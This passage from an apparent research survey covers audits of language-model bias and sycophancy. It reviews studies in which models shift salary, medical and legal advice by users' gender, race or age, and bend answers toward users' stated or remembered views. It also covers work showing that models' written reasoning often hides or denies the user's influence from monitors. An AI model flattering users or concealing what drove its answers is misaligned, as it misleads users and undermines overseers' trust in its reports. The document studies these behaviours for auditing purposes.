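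To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, compare the answers. Software first removed identifying information from the chats, and GPT-4o returned only statistics and generic descriptions of the differences. The researchers used two public collections of chats for published examples and checks by human raters. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method on public prompts but can't reproduce the main results.

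The researchers gave GPT-4o two answers to the same message and had it judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. They left out which name had produced which answer. When they included this information, GPT-4o labeled almost every difference harmful, and often did so again after they switched the names.

Because answers vary at random, some pairs will look like stereotypes even if the name has no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes. In their "ECE" example, ChatGPT suggested education projects to "Anthony" 5% of the time and to "Ashley" about half the time. Let *p* be the probability of an education answer for the woman's name and *q* the probability for the man's. If GPT-4o objects to every pair in which the woman gets education and the man engineering, the score is

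*p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*,

or about 0.45 here. If both probabilities were 0.5, a quarter of the pairs would look like a stereotype and another quarter like its reverse, and the score would be zero. The study had no paraphrase baseline, but it drew many names for each group and used a signed score, so the quirks of any one name should largely cancel out.

Human raters mostly agreed with GPT-4o about gender. On a sample of 50 answer pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating and agreed in direction 90% of the time. Agreement was weaker for race. In comparisons of answers to Hispanic and White names, the correlation was 0.34 and the direction matched 42% of the time, so the racial results are much less reliable.

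The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers across 100,000 random chats. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports that names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains on older models. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, at about 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*.

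Eloundou and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers, greatly reduced these biases. Since the rate depends on training, developers need to measure it again for every new model. OpenAI included a first-person fairness evaluation in its system cards for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 (July 2026). The rates above are for models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for these newer ones.

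The 0.1% figure counts only differences that GPT-4o classified as harmful stereotypes, so it is not the share of answers that depended on the name. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to list any consistent differences, it rated the answers to women's names as simpler in about 53% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with its judgments of simple language. Stories written for women more often had a female main character, which some users might like. This kind of grading could also miss a consistent salary gap, because $118,000 and $125,000 both look reasonable when a grader sees one pair at a time.

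### Names in requests for salary advice

Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reported on the salary study by Born and colleagues, which analyzed 86,000 AI responses. Averaged over the four models in the study's larger experiment, recommendations were $5,820 higher for candidates with men's names than for those with women's names. Born and colleagues put little weight on that average because the models differed so much, and emphasize that the gap had the same direction in all four.

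The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In the smaller experiment, which used open-ended requests, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the larger experiment, the models ranked 25 employment terms by priority. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. None of the prompts mentioned children or family, yet the models' priorities closely matched 500 American adults' ratings of how strongly each term was associated with a caregiver or a breadwinner (a rank correlation of −0.71).

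The paper describes neither a paraphrase baseline nor a version without gender cues. Random effects of wording are unlikely to favor men in all four models and across several names for each sex, so a baseline would matter most for the smallest gap, Llama 3.3 70B's. A version without gender cues would show whether women's names lower the figure or men's names raise it. Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names and acknowledge that a name can suggest age or social class as well as sex.

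These averages are much smaller than some examples in the press. The Next Web (2025) illustrated another salary study with two answers from OpenAI's o3 model, which suggested $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man with the same qualifications. A single pair of answers can't show how much of the $120,000 difference was due to chance.

### Different cues for the same identity

Weeber and colleagues used six cues to the user's identity. Four put a name or an explicit statement either in the system prompt, which holds the instructions that come before the user's message, or in the message itself. The other two were a real conversation by someone with the characteristic in question and a synthetic one. They asked the models 1,666 questions and collected more than 10.5 million answers. Some questions asked for advice on salaries, health, law or government benefits. Others asked the model to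 check medical claims, judge personal disputes from Reddit or write about political issues.

Eight tasks and three characteristics (age, gender and race) made 24 combinations. Answers differed significantly between groups in 1 of the 24 when the cue was a name in the system prompt, in 20 when the user stated the characteristic, and in 9 when the cue was real conversations. In only 2 of those 9 did any other cue produce exactly the same differences.

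An auditor who relied on names in the system prompt would therefore have found almost no differences in these models, while one who used explicit statements would have found them nearly everywhere. Both results would be correct for the cue tested. OpenAI's study used stored names, which may partly explain its low rates. Explicit statements may instead inflate the rates, because someone who writes "I am a 60-year-old woman" before a question seems to want that taken into account. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models interpret such statements this way, and they recommend testing several cues before making any claim about bias.

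On the Reddit disputes and the political writing task, stating the user's race in the prompt also reversed the differences between Black and White users that had appeared with conversations.

Weeber and colleagues also found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the answers that different cues produced. These correlations are high because most of the variation in answers comes from the questions. A surgeon will get a higher salary figure than a cashier whichever cue the prompt contains, so the answers for two cues can be almost perfectly correlated even if women get lower figures than men with one cue but not with the other.

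The result for real conversations warrants some caution because the researchers used only five conversations for each group and didn't control what they were about. Five conversations by older users and five by younger ones will differ in many ways besides age, and any of these differences could have changed the answers.

Explicit statements of identity can also affect tone. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor Llama 3.1 70B refused to give career advice, whatever the user's stated age, sex or nationality. But GPT-4 used significantly more cautious wording with younger men, while Llama's answers varied more in how positive they sounded. The study used one answer per prompt and had no paraphrase baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of this was a response to identity.

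A swap that seems to change one cue may change several. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) studied hiring, where the person described is a job candidate, not the user. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying gender and ethnicity but keeping work history, education and skills the same. All five models gave the men's versions higher average salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic".

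To separate the two influences, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each type of name line (name, title and pronouns) with each type of wording. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and recruiter role, while the name line raised it in only four, where it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An audit that always changed the name line and wording together would have attributed the whole gap to the candidate's gender.

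### Real conversation histories

Most users never state their identity, but what they write may still reveal it. Kearney and colleagues took their real conversations from PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They followed these conversations with test questions about health, law, politics, government benefits and salaries, and tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

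The answers differed between groups in every subject. Given the same symptoms, both models were more likely to tell most non-White groups to seek medical attention and less likely to tell older users to. They were less likely to tell women they qualified for a benefit, although the eligibility rules didn't depend on gender. The two models tended to favor the same groups on medical and political questions but opposite groups on legal ones, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

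The study's design affects how often such differences appear. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers picked those on which each model was least certain, where even a weak influence can change the answer. They counted a question as sensitive to identity if the difference had a p-value below 0.05, a threshold that about 5% of questions would pass by chance. For some groups, more than half the questions in a subject passed, which chance can't explain. But the count doesn't measure how large the differences were.

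Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, measured the size of these differences. They again used PRISM, along with 26,521 conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset. They put 50 of Kearney and colleagues' questions on each subject to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and recorded the models' answers instead of the probabilities. Where salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes/no questions, groups differed by at most 4.92 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions in 50.

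Recommended salaries for two individual conversations, however, could differ by as much as $20,000. Comparing this figure with the gaps between group averages overstates the contrast, because it comes from the most extreme individuals, and averaging largely cancels out individual differences. Still, a user's history can clearly change the recommended salary a great deal even when the user's group hardly affects it.

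To test whether models can tell who wrote a conversation, the researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to guess seven characteristics of each PRISM user. It did better than always guessing the most common group for only two, gender and English proficiency.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a characteristic from a model's activations, on Gemma and Llama. In some later layers, the probes generally did slightly better than guessing. Their best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group. These weak results make it less likely that the models infer a user's identity and then adjust their answers. They don't rule it out, because the probes can detect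 only information stored in a simple form, and the researchers read the activations at just one position in the text.

### Topic as a proxy for identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues next used regression models to test how well the user's characteristics and the conversation's topic, emotions, politeness and readability predicted the answers. Topic was generally the best predictor. Models gave higher salary figures to users who had talked about luxury travel, and lower ones to users who had talked about tight budgets or looking for a job. Other links are harder to explain. For example, models more often referred users to a doctor after a conversation about pets.

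The regression explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary figures on the Community Alignment Dataset. The dataset's organizers supplied the opening message in about three quarters of its English conversations, so the topics of those conversations can't simply reflect what certain kinds of people choose to discuss. This makes it more likely that the topic itself changed the answer.

The researchers also compared pairs of users directly on PRISM, where users chose what to talk about. The figures below are the average differences between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in each pair.

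| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The answers for two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by almost $1,500. A different topic added about $180 to that difference, and a different group added $14 or less, so most of the variation came from something else. The topic categories were broad, with only 22 for most of the collection, and two conversations about travel can suggest very different budgets.

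Topics are not evenly distributed among users, however. In PRISM, younger people talked about job searches more often, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. Suppose that a conversation about job searching lowers the recommended salary by $1,500, and that 12% of younger users but only 4% of older ones have had such a conversation. Younger users would then receive figures that were lower by

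(0.12 − 0.04) × $1,500 = $120

on average, even if the model had no idea how old anyone was. This also shows how a large effect on individuals can produce a small gap between groups.

People can disagree about whether this counts as dependence on identity. One view is that it doesn't, because an older user with the same conversation history would have received the same figure. Statisticians would say that age has no direct effect here. Deleting every user's age would also leave the gap unchanged, because the model never used their ages.

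Another view is that differences in advice that arise from topic are part of the total effect of age, because a user of a different age would probably have talked about different things. Neplenbroek and colleagues lean toward this view and call topic a proxy for identity, since the disparities are real for the groups that receive worse advice. Comparing only users who discuss the same topics would remove this part of the gap from the results.

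Which effect to measure depends on whether an audit is meant to find out if a model treats women differently because they are women (the direct effect) or if women end up with worse advice (the total effect). Either way, the model is tailoring its answer to the user, since an interest in luxury travel is also a personal detail. There is little reason for a salary recommendation for a specified job to depend on that interest.

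Topic explains only part of the association with identity. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of users' characteristics typically fell by about 14%. The remaining influence could reflect finer differences in topic, writing style or some inference about the user. The researchers also told the models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but this helped only with the political questions.

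### Why the findings clash

The estimates of how gender affects salary figures differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Study | Cue | Difference in recommended salary |
|---|---|---|
| Born and colleagues | Stated sex | Men $2,408 higher |
| Born and colleagues | First names and pronouns | Men $1,594 to $15,915 higher |
| Kearney and colleagues | Real conversations | Women higher in Llama 3, by no more than just over $400 |
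| Neplenbroek and colleagues | Real conversations | On the order of $100 between gender groups |

Differences are smallest in real conversations, where gender is hardest to detect, but those studies also used other models and questions, so the weaker cue may not be the only reason. Results for age conflict, even though three studies used the same set of salary questions. Kearney and colleagues found lower figures for older users, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower ones for younger users. Weeber and colleagues found that older users got up to $5,000 more, but only when the prompt stated their age. A model might reasonably assume that a 60-year-old has more experience, but it has no reason to assume this from a conversation about recipes.

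The measured bias also depends on the task. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova et al., 2025) found the clearest bias in salary advice and almost none in answers to benchmark questions. A model can even favor different groups on different tasks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, models rated women as more qualified and more hireable than men, but most of them still recommended paying women less. An auditor who tested only hiring, and not pay, would have concluded that these models favored women.

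Many studies also require the model to answer with one word or number. A chatbot asked whether to see a doctor about poor sleep would normally explain when a visit makes sense, and might give every user the same explanation. If it has to say "yes" or "no", a slight shift in probability can reverse the answer. Short answers can also hide differences, such as the cautious tone that Amiri-Margavi and colleagues measured or the negotiation priorities in Born and colleagues' study.

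It isn't clear whether open-ended tasks or yes/no questions reveal more tailoring. In Weeber and colleagues' study, yes/no judgments of Reddit disputes showed significant differences in 11 of 18 combinations of cue and characteristic, while the open-ended writing task showed them in only 3. But yes/no questions about politics also showed only 3, and OpenAI found the most stereotypes in stories, a highly open-ended task.

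Finally, a statistically significant difference may be very small. With *n* independent answers for each of two groups, the standard error of the gap is √(2/*n*) standard deviations of the answers. For 10,000 answers per group, this is 0.014, so a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would usually be significant. Born and colleagues had about 10,000 answers per sex for each model, but their gaps were much larger, from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. The gender gaps of around $100 in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study were also significant, but few people would notice $100 in a salary negotiation.

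This distinction also helps reconcile the two studies of real conversations. Kearney and colleagues counted significant shifts in the probability of "yes", while Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer itself. Many of those shifts may have been too small to change the answer.

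## Answers bent toward the user's views, and whether the model admits it

A user's opinions are personal details too, and a model can pick them up from a profile, a saved memory or a remark in the question. Their effect on an answer is harder to audit than that of age or sex, because an answer can agree with the user for good reasons. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can also check whether that reasoning mentions the user's view.

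### Why agreement is not enough

The usual test goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022). They had a language model write short biographies of imaginary users with known views. They put each biography before a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research, and counted how often the model's answer matched the view that user would hold. The largest models matched the user's view on more than 90% of the philosophy and research questions.

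A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the answers depended on the user. A model that always gives liberal answers will agree with every liberal. The auditor needs similar numbers of users on both sides of each question, so that a model with fixed opinions agrees with only about half of them.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn this comparison into a score. They add a remark to the end of a question that leans toward one answer ("I think maybe it's A") or away from it ("I think it's not A"), and leave everything else unchanged. If *P*₊ is the share of questions on which the model gives the chosen answer after a remark in its favor, and *P*₋ the share after a remark against it, then

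*S* = log₁₀[(*P*₊ + τ) / (*P*₋ + τ)],

where τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A model that says "yes" to 60% of questions when the user leans toward "yes" and to 30% when the user leans toward "no" scores log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A model that ignores the user scores zero.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 questions from each of three datasets. On moral disputes from Reddit, the average score ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which means the models were roughly 1.3 to 3.3 times as likely to give a verdict after a remark in favor of it as after a remark against it. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved slightly away from the user's view on debate questions. Mistral's score of 5.97 in one condition reflects the choice of τ (0.000001) as much as the model, because with 500 questions the score can exceed 2.7 only if the model never gives the chosen answer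 after a remark against it.

The score doesn't require correct answers or a judge model, but it can't distinguish sycophancy from reasonable deference. A model that can't determine which of two essays is better might reasonably give some weight to the user's opinion.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. An overall agreement rate doesn't separate this from appropriate agreement. If half of users' claims are true, a model that agrees with only the true ones has an agreement rate of 50%, and so does a model that agrees at random half the time. To distinguish the two models, a grader has to know which claims are true.

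Their grader, a language model, first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags the response if it fails to challenge a claim that warrants correction. The grader agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples, and with expert labels on 93% of another 99. Grading errors that are equally common with and without a user profile would make the profile's effect look smaller, but wouldn't make an effect appear where there was none.

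The distinction also affects explanations of where sycophancy comes from. A common theory is that models become sycophantic because companies train them on human ratings and people prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. For invalid moral claims, raters in Chatbot Arena favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while those in the Community Alignment Dataset slightly favored the less agreeable one.

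### A profile that fits the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues next tested whether information about the user increases inappropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with one of 953 invented users. The messages contained claims about facts, morals, the user's own qualities or work, and the nature of AI. Fourteen models answered every message under 13 conditions, which differed in what came before the message.

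| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 points |
| One-paragraph profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about science, math and coding | −1.45 points |
| Long personal conversation, by this or another user | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| This user's profile, then the science conversation | +2.42 points |
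| This user's profile, then this user's conversation | +3.53 points |

The matching profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Before any profile was added, the models' rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An increase of 0.3 points would more than double the lowest of these rates.

The other user's profile is the most important control. Any profile makes the prompt longer and signals that the chatbot should serve a particular person, and either could make a model more agreeable, whoever the profile describes. Someone else's profile does both but describes the wrong person. Since adding it changed little, most of the 6.97 points must come from the fit between the profile and the message. The control serves the same purpose as Yang and colleagues' paraphrase baseline, and it turns a comparison of answers with and without a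 profile into a proper swap test.

The control is imperfect because a profile of a city lawyer in front of a message about the user's farm might make a model more careful, which would hide part of any general effect. The process that produced the messages also aimed them at particular users, so the effect is probably larger than for ordinary questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real users receive such answers.

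A long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement even when it belonged to someone else, so part of the increase can't depend on who the user is. The model may be continuing the friendly tone of the earlier exchange. An auditor who compared a chatbot with its memory on and off would count the whole increase as tailoring to the user. Swapping in another person's history would show that some of the increase occurs regardless of whose history the model sees.

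The profile also added less, 3.87 points instead of 6.97, when 32,000 tokens of science conversation separated it from the message. An audit that always puts the profile right before the question may therefore overstate the profile's effect late in a long chat.

### Real histories and saved memories

Models may flatter invented users more readily than real ones, whose conversations are mostly about unrelated things. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then presented five models with ten everyday conflicts from Reddit in which readers had blamed the person who posted. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. When the models had no information about the user, 30% to 73% of answers were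 sycophantic.

Adding a memory profile that summarized a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. In the first three models, the full conversations had much smaller effects of 12, 2 and 4 points.

These increases are larger than those in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, but they are weaker evidence of dependence on the user. The prompt that contained the memory profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and that instruction alone may have made the models more agreeable. There was also no condition with another student's profile. The real conversations did have a control, which was a set of unrelated synthetic chats of the same length. In Gemini, the synthetic chats raised the rate by 9 points and the real conversations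 by 12, so most of the increase required no information about the user. In Llama the figures were 15 and 25 points, though the researchers had to exclude many of Llama's contexts because they produced gibberish.

A second part of the study tested whether answers moved toward the students' politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. The history had no significant effect overall. But when a model could guess the student's politics correctly, the ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale. This is consistent with the models inferring a user's views and then using them, but it does not prove it, because students whose politics are easy to guess may also have talked about different things.

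In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, a model asked whether the Great Wall is visible from space might have a memory that the user learned at school that it is. These remarks lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised its share of sycophantic answers from 24.3% to 52.3%.

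*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models sets of saved memories followed by 200 neutral questions that called for an objective answer, and judged whether the user's beliefs had improperly influenced the response. The median failure rate was 97.8%.

Two features of the design explain much of that figure. An automated search generated the questions and kept those on which models failed most clearly, so they are far from typical. And a question counted as failed if even one of three responses was bad. If each response fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in three is

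1 − (1 − *p*)³.

A rate of 97.8% then corresponds to *p* = 0.72 for a single response. For GPT-5.2, the best performer at 59%, *p* would be about 0.26. These conversions are rough because real questions vary in difficulty, but they are closer to what a user would see on such a question.

Even on questions selected in this way, failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories did influence the answers. When the researchers let through only memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the models then also missed nearly all the memories they should have used.

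Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found a similar effect with four ways of storing and retrieving memories. They scored how well models resisted factual errors in a user's question, from 0 (gave in) to 100 (fully resisted). GPT-4o Mini scored 81 without memories and between 38 and 44 with them. On moral and social dilemmas, where a model can fail by taking the user's side regardless of the circumstances, its score fell from 83 to between 43 and 51.

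### A null result on exam questions

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, seem to contradict all this. They gave nine models about 500 philosophy and 500 law questions, and had the user declare a strong belief in a wrong answer. In one condition, a description of the user came first, with randomly chosen traits such as age, income and personality. The description did not significantly change how often the model adopted the wrong answer for eight of the nine models in philosophy and seven in law. On the law questions, Mistral Small 3.2 even agreed with the user less often with the description than without it (57.2% against 67.8%).

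A single model's result isn't strong evidence of no effect. With 500 questions per condition and agreement near 50%, agreement has to rise by about 6 points to be significant in a simple comparison of the two rates. That comparison would miss a true rise of 7 points about four times in ten. But the averages over the nine models also suggest that the effect was small. The user's stated belief lowered accuracy in philosophy by 14 points without the description and by 15 points with it.

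The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they changed different things and counted different outcomes.

| Study | What changed | What counted as sycophantic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Profile that fits the user's message | Not challenging a claim that warrants it | +6.97 points on average |
| Jain and colleagues | Real memory profile, with an instruction to personalize | Finding no fault with a user whom others blamed | +16 to +45 points in three of five models |
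| Xiang and colleagues | Memory that points to a wrong answer | Giving the wrong answer in the memory | +28 points in DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Memories of the user's beliefs, on questions chosen for failure | Improper influence in any of three responses | Median failure rate of 97.8% |
| Kelley and Riedl | Random traits, added to a wrong answer the user had already stated | Choosing the user's wrong answer | No significant change in eight of nine models (philosophy) |

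In Kelley and Riedl's experiment, the user pushed for the wrong answer in both conditions, and the added traits, such as age and income, had nothing to do with the question, so they gave the model no further reason to agree. The closest equivalent in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study is the profile of a different user, which also had little effect. In the memory studies, by contrast, the added text contained the user's belief or something closely related to it. Together, the results suggest that models bend their answers much more in response to what a profile reveals about the user's position on the question than to the mere presence of a profile.

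The effect of a profile also depends on the form of the answer. Kelley and Riedl's exam questions allowed only a single letter, but in their debates, where models answered freely, an unrelated profile could have a large effect on tone. When a user disagreed with Qwen3 235B, its reply was less confident and more open with a random profile than without one in 84.5% of comparisons. A neutral text about Washington, D.C., had no effect (50.0%), while one or two sentences of demographic facts had almost as much effect as the full profile (83.5%).

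Tone and substance did not always change in the same direction. Over ten rounds of debate, the profile alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often, although arguments based on the user's personal experience did. When users asked for personal advice, answers given with a profile were usually warmer and more tentative, but they also questioned the user's view of the problem more often. Measuring only warmth would have made these answers seem more sycophantic.

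### Does the written reasoning mention the user's view?

When a model changes its answer to suit the user, its written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, could show this. Companies and researchers read this text, or have other models read it, to find out why a model answered as it did. This works only if the text reflects what determined the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

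The hint test checks for it. The auditor asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with an added remark such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the auditor reads the reasoning to see whether it says that the remark played a part. The result is

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint) / (all answers that changed to the hint).

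This test is a swap test with an extra step, so it too needs a baseline. Suppose a hint moves 20 answers in 100 to the suggested option, and a neutral sentence of the same length moves 5. The hint then accounts for about 15 of the changes. If the model's reasoning cites the hint in 6 cases, the disclosure rate is closer to 6 in 15 (40%) than to 6 in 20 (30%), because the hint did not cause the other 5 or so changes.

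Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of whether models admit what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They steered GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward wrong answers, for example by having the user suggest one. The models then wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned what had steered the model.

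Developers later trained "reasoning models" to think at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that these models' stated reasoning was more faithful than that of earlier models, but still often unfaithful. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

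Newer results suggest that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better disclosure. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured disclosure by prediction. A second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. It can succeed only if the reasoning reveals whether the hint was decisive. They summarize its performance as

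√(*recall* × (1 − *false-alarm rate*)),

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor catches. Before any special training, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored about 35%. Having OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reason at greater length made almost no difference either.

Hase and Potts improved disclosure by having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning to state the hint's influence, then training it on the rewrites. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor's recall for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains also extended to kinds of hint not included in the training.

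In one of their examples, the user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat the last donut although her husband had said he would have it for breakfast. The user adds that they think the answer is no. Without that remark, the model said yes. With it, the untrained model noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, but then argued for "no" because the offense was minor. The trained model first argued that eating the donut was wrong, and then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

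The untrained model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion without stating that the opinion had changed the answer. An auditor who searched the reasoning for mentions of the user would have counted this as disclosure. The trained model still gave the sycophantic answer, because the training rewards honesty about the hint rather than independence from it.

The training helped very little with hints against an answer rather than for one: the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57%. A separate version of the training, which used varied changes to the question instead of hints, improved the monitor's predictions by about 2 points, and skills from one version didn't transfer to the other. The hints were explicit suggestions, and Hase and Potts did not test whether a model would disclose the influence of a name, an age or an old memory, which may be harder for it to report.

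*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to report a more favorable result. It tested five models on image questions about geometry, clocks, medical slides and social stereotypes, kept the questions they answered correctly, and then had a user assert a wrong answer. Judge models assessed separately whether each model gave in to the user in its reasoning and in its final answer. The two rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.8 points when the user objected after a first correct answer. Models rarely gave in only in their reasoning or only in their answer.

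The models may still not have disclosed the user's influence. The judges could see that the reasoning had shifted in the user's favor because they knew the correct answer and had the model's original reasoning. Someone who reads only the final version may find a confident description of a medical slide that happens to support what the user said. The reasoning is wrong in the same direction as the answer, but it may not mention the user's influence.

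To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers, Islam and colleagues restored the model's original, correct reasoning, left the user's claim in the prompt, and had the model write only the final answer. On math problems, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers became correct again. On medical slides, only 31.4% did, so most answers still followed the user despite the correct reasoning. The math result may partly reflect copying, because a correct solution usually ends with the answer. The experiment covered three models and only the questions on which they had given sycophantic answers under every kind of pressure.

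The wording of the hint also affects how often it sways the answer, and so how often the model has an influence to disclose. In Islam and colleagues' tests, a flat statement of the wrong answer swayed 58% of answers, while a statement that stressed the user's conviction swayed only 24%. Bhalla and Gligorić found the opposite, with agreement rising as the user sounded more certain. A disclosure rate measured with one type of hint may therefore not apply to another.

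### What silence and denial are worth

An auditor can use Hase and Potts' figures to estimate how much can be learned from reasoning that doesn't mention the user. Suppose the user's view changed 10% of a chatbot's answers, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 3% of the others. The table shows the probability that the user's view changed a particular answer, depending on what the monitor found in the reasoning.

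| | Recall of 12% (before training) | Recall of 87% (after training) |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor finds no influence | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| The monitor finds influence | 31% | 76% |

If the untrained model doesn't say that its answer depended on the user, the probability that it did falls only from 10% to 9.2%, so the model's silence is almost useless as evidence. After training, silence lowers the probability to 1.5%, but that figure holds only for the kinds of hint and question on which someone has measured the recall. An auditor would need a new measurement for saved profiles, and further training could also change the figure.

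A model's admission that the user's view influenced its answer is stronger evidence than its silence, though most such admissions from the untrained model would be false alarms. The auditor can check an admission by removing the user's view and asking the question again.

A denial is a direct statement, volunteered or given when asked, that the user's details played no part in the answer. It may not be more informative than silence, because it is text from the same model and developers can train models to deny information they have. Its value as evidence depends on how often the model makes the same statement when it is false. If the model denies any influence in 97% of the cases where the user's details made no difference and in 95% of the cases where they did, an auditor can learn almost nothing from a denial.

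Models seem to have some ability to report on themselves. When Hase and Potts explained the prediction test to a Qwen3 model in the prompt, its reasoning became more informative, though training improved the monitor's score by another 25 points. A model's promise to be neutral is less reliable. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to be sycophantic left some unchanged and made others, including Llama 4 Scout, more sycophantic.

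An auditor can measure how reliable a model's denials are by running swap tests to find which answers depend on the user, then asking the model about both the answers that do and the answers that don't. If a swap test shows a clear effect and the model denies it or doesn't mention it, the finding still stands, and the tailoring is hidden.

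## Attribution scores: which words in the prompt moved the answer

A swap test requires the auditor to guess which detail might matter. A saved profile can hold dozens of details, and the one that lowered a woman's salary figure may be something nobody thought to swap, such as a note about a sick parent. Attribution methods start from an answer the model has already given and assign each part of the prompt an attribution score, a number that represents how much that part contributed to the answer.

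*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways that text can contribute to a statement, by supporting it or by causing the model to make it. A citation usually shows only support. For example, a note about low local wages in a user's profile supports a figure of $118,000, even if the model produced that figure because the user is a woman. An audit for tailoring needs to identify the text that caused the answer.

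### Deleting parts of the prompt

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part at a time. Let *R* be the answer and *C* the profile, split into sentences *s₁* to *s_d*. The score of sentence *s_i* is

log *p*(*R* | *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *s_i*).

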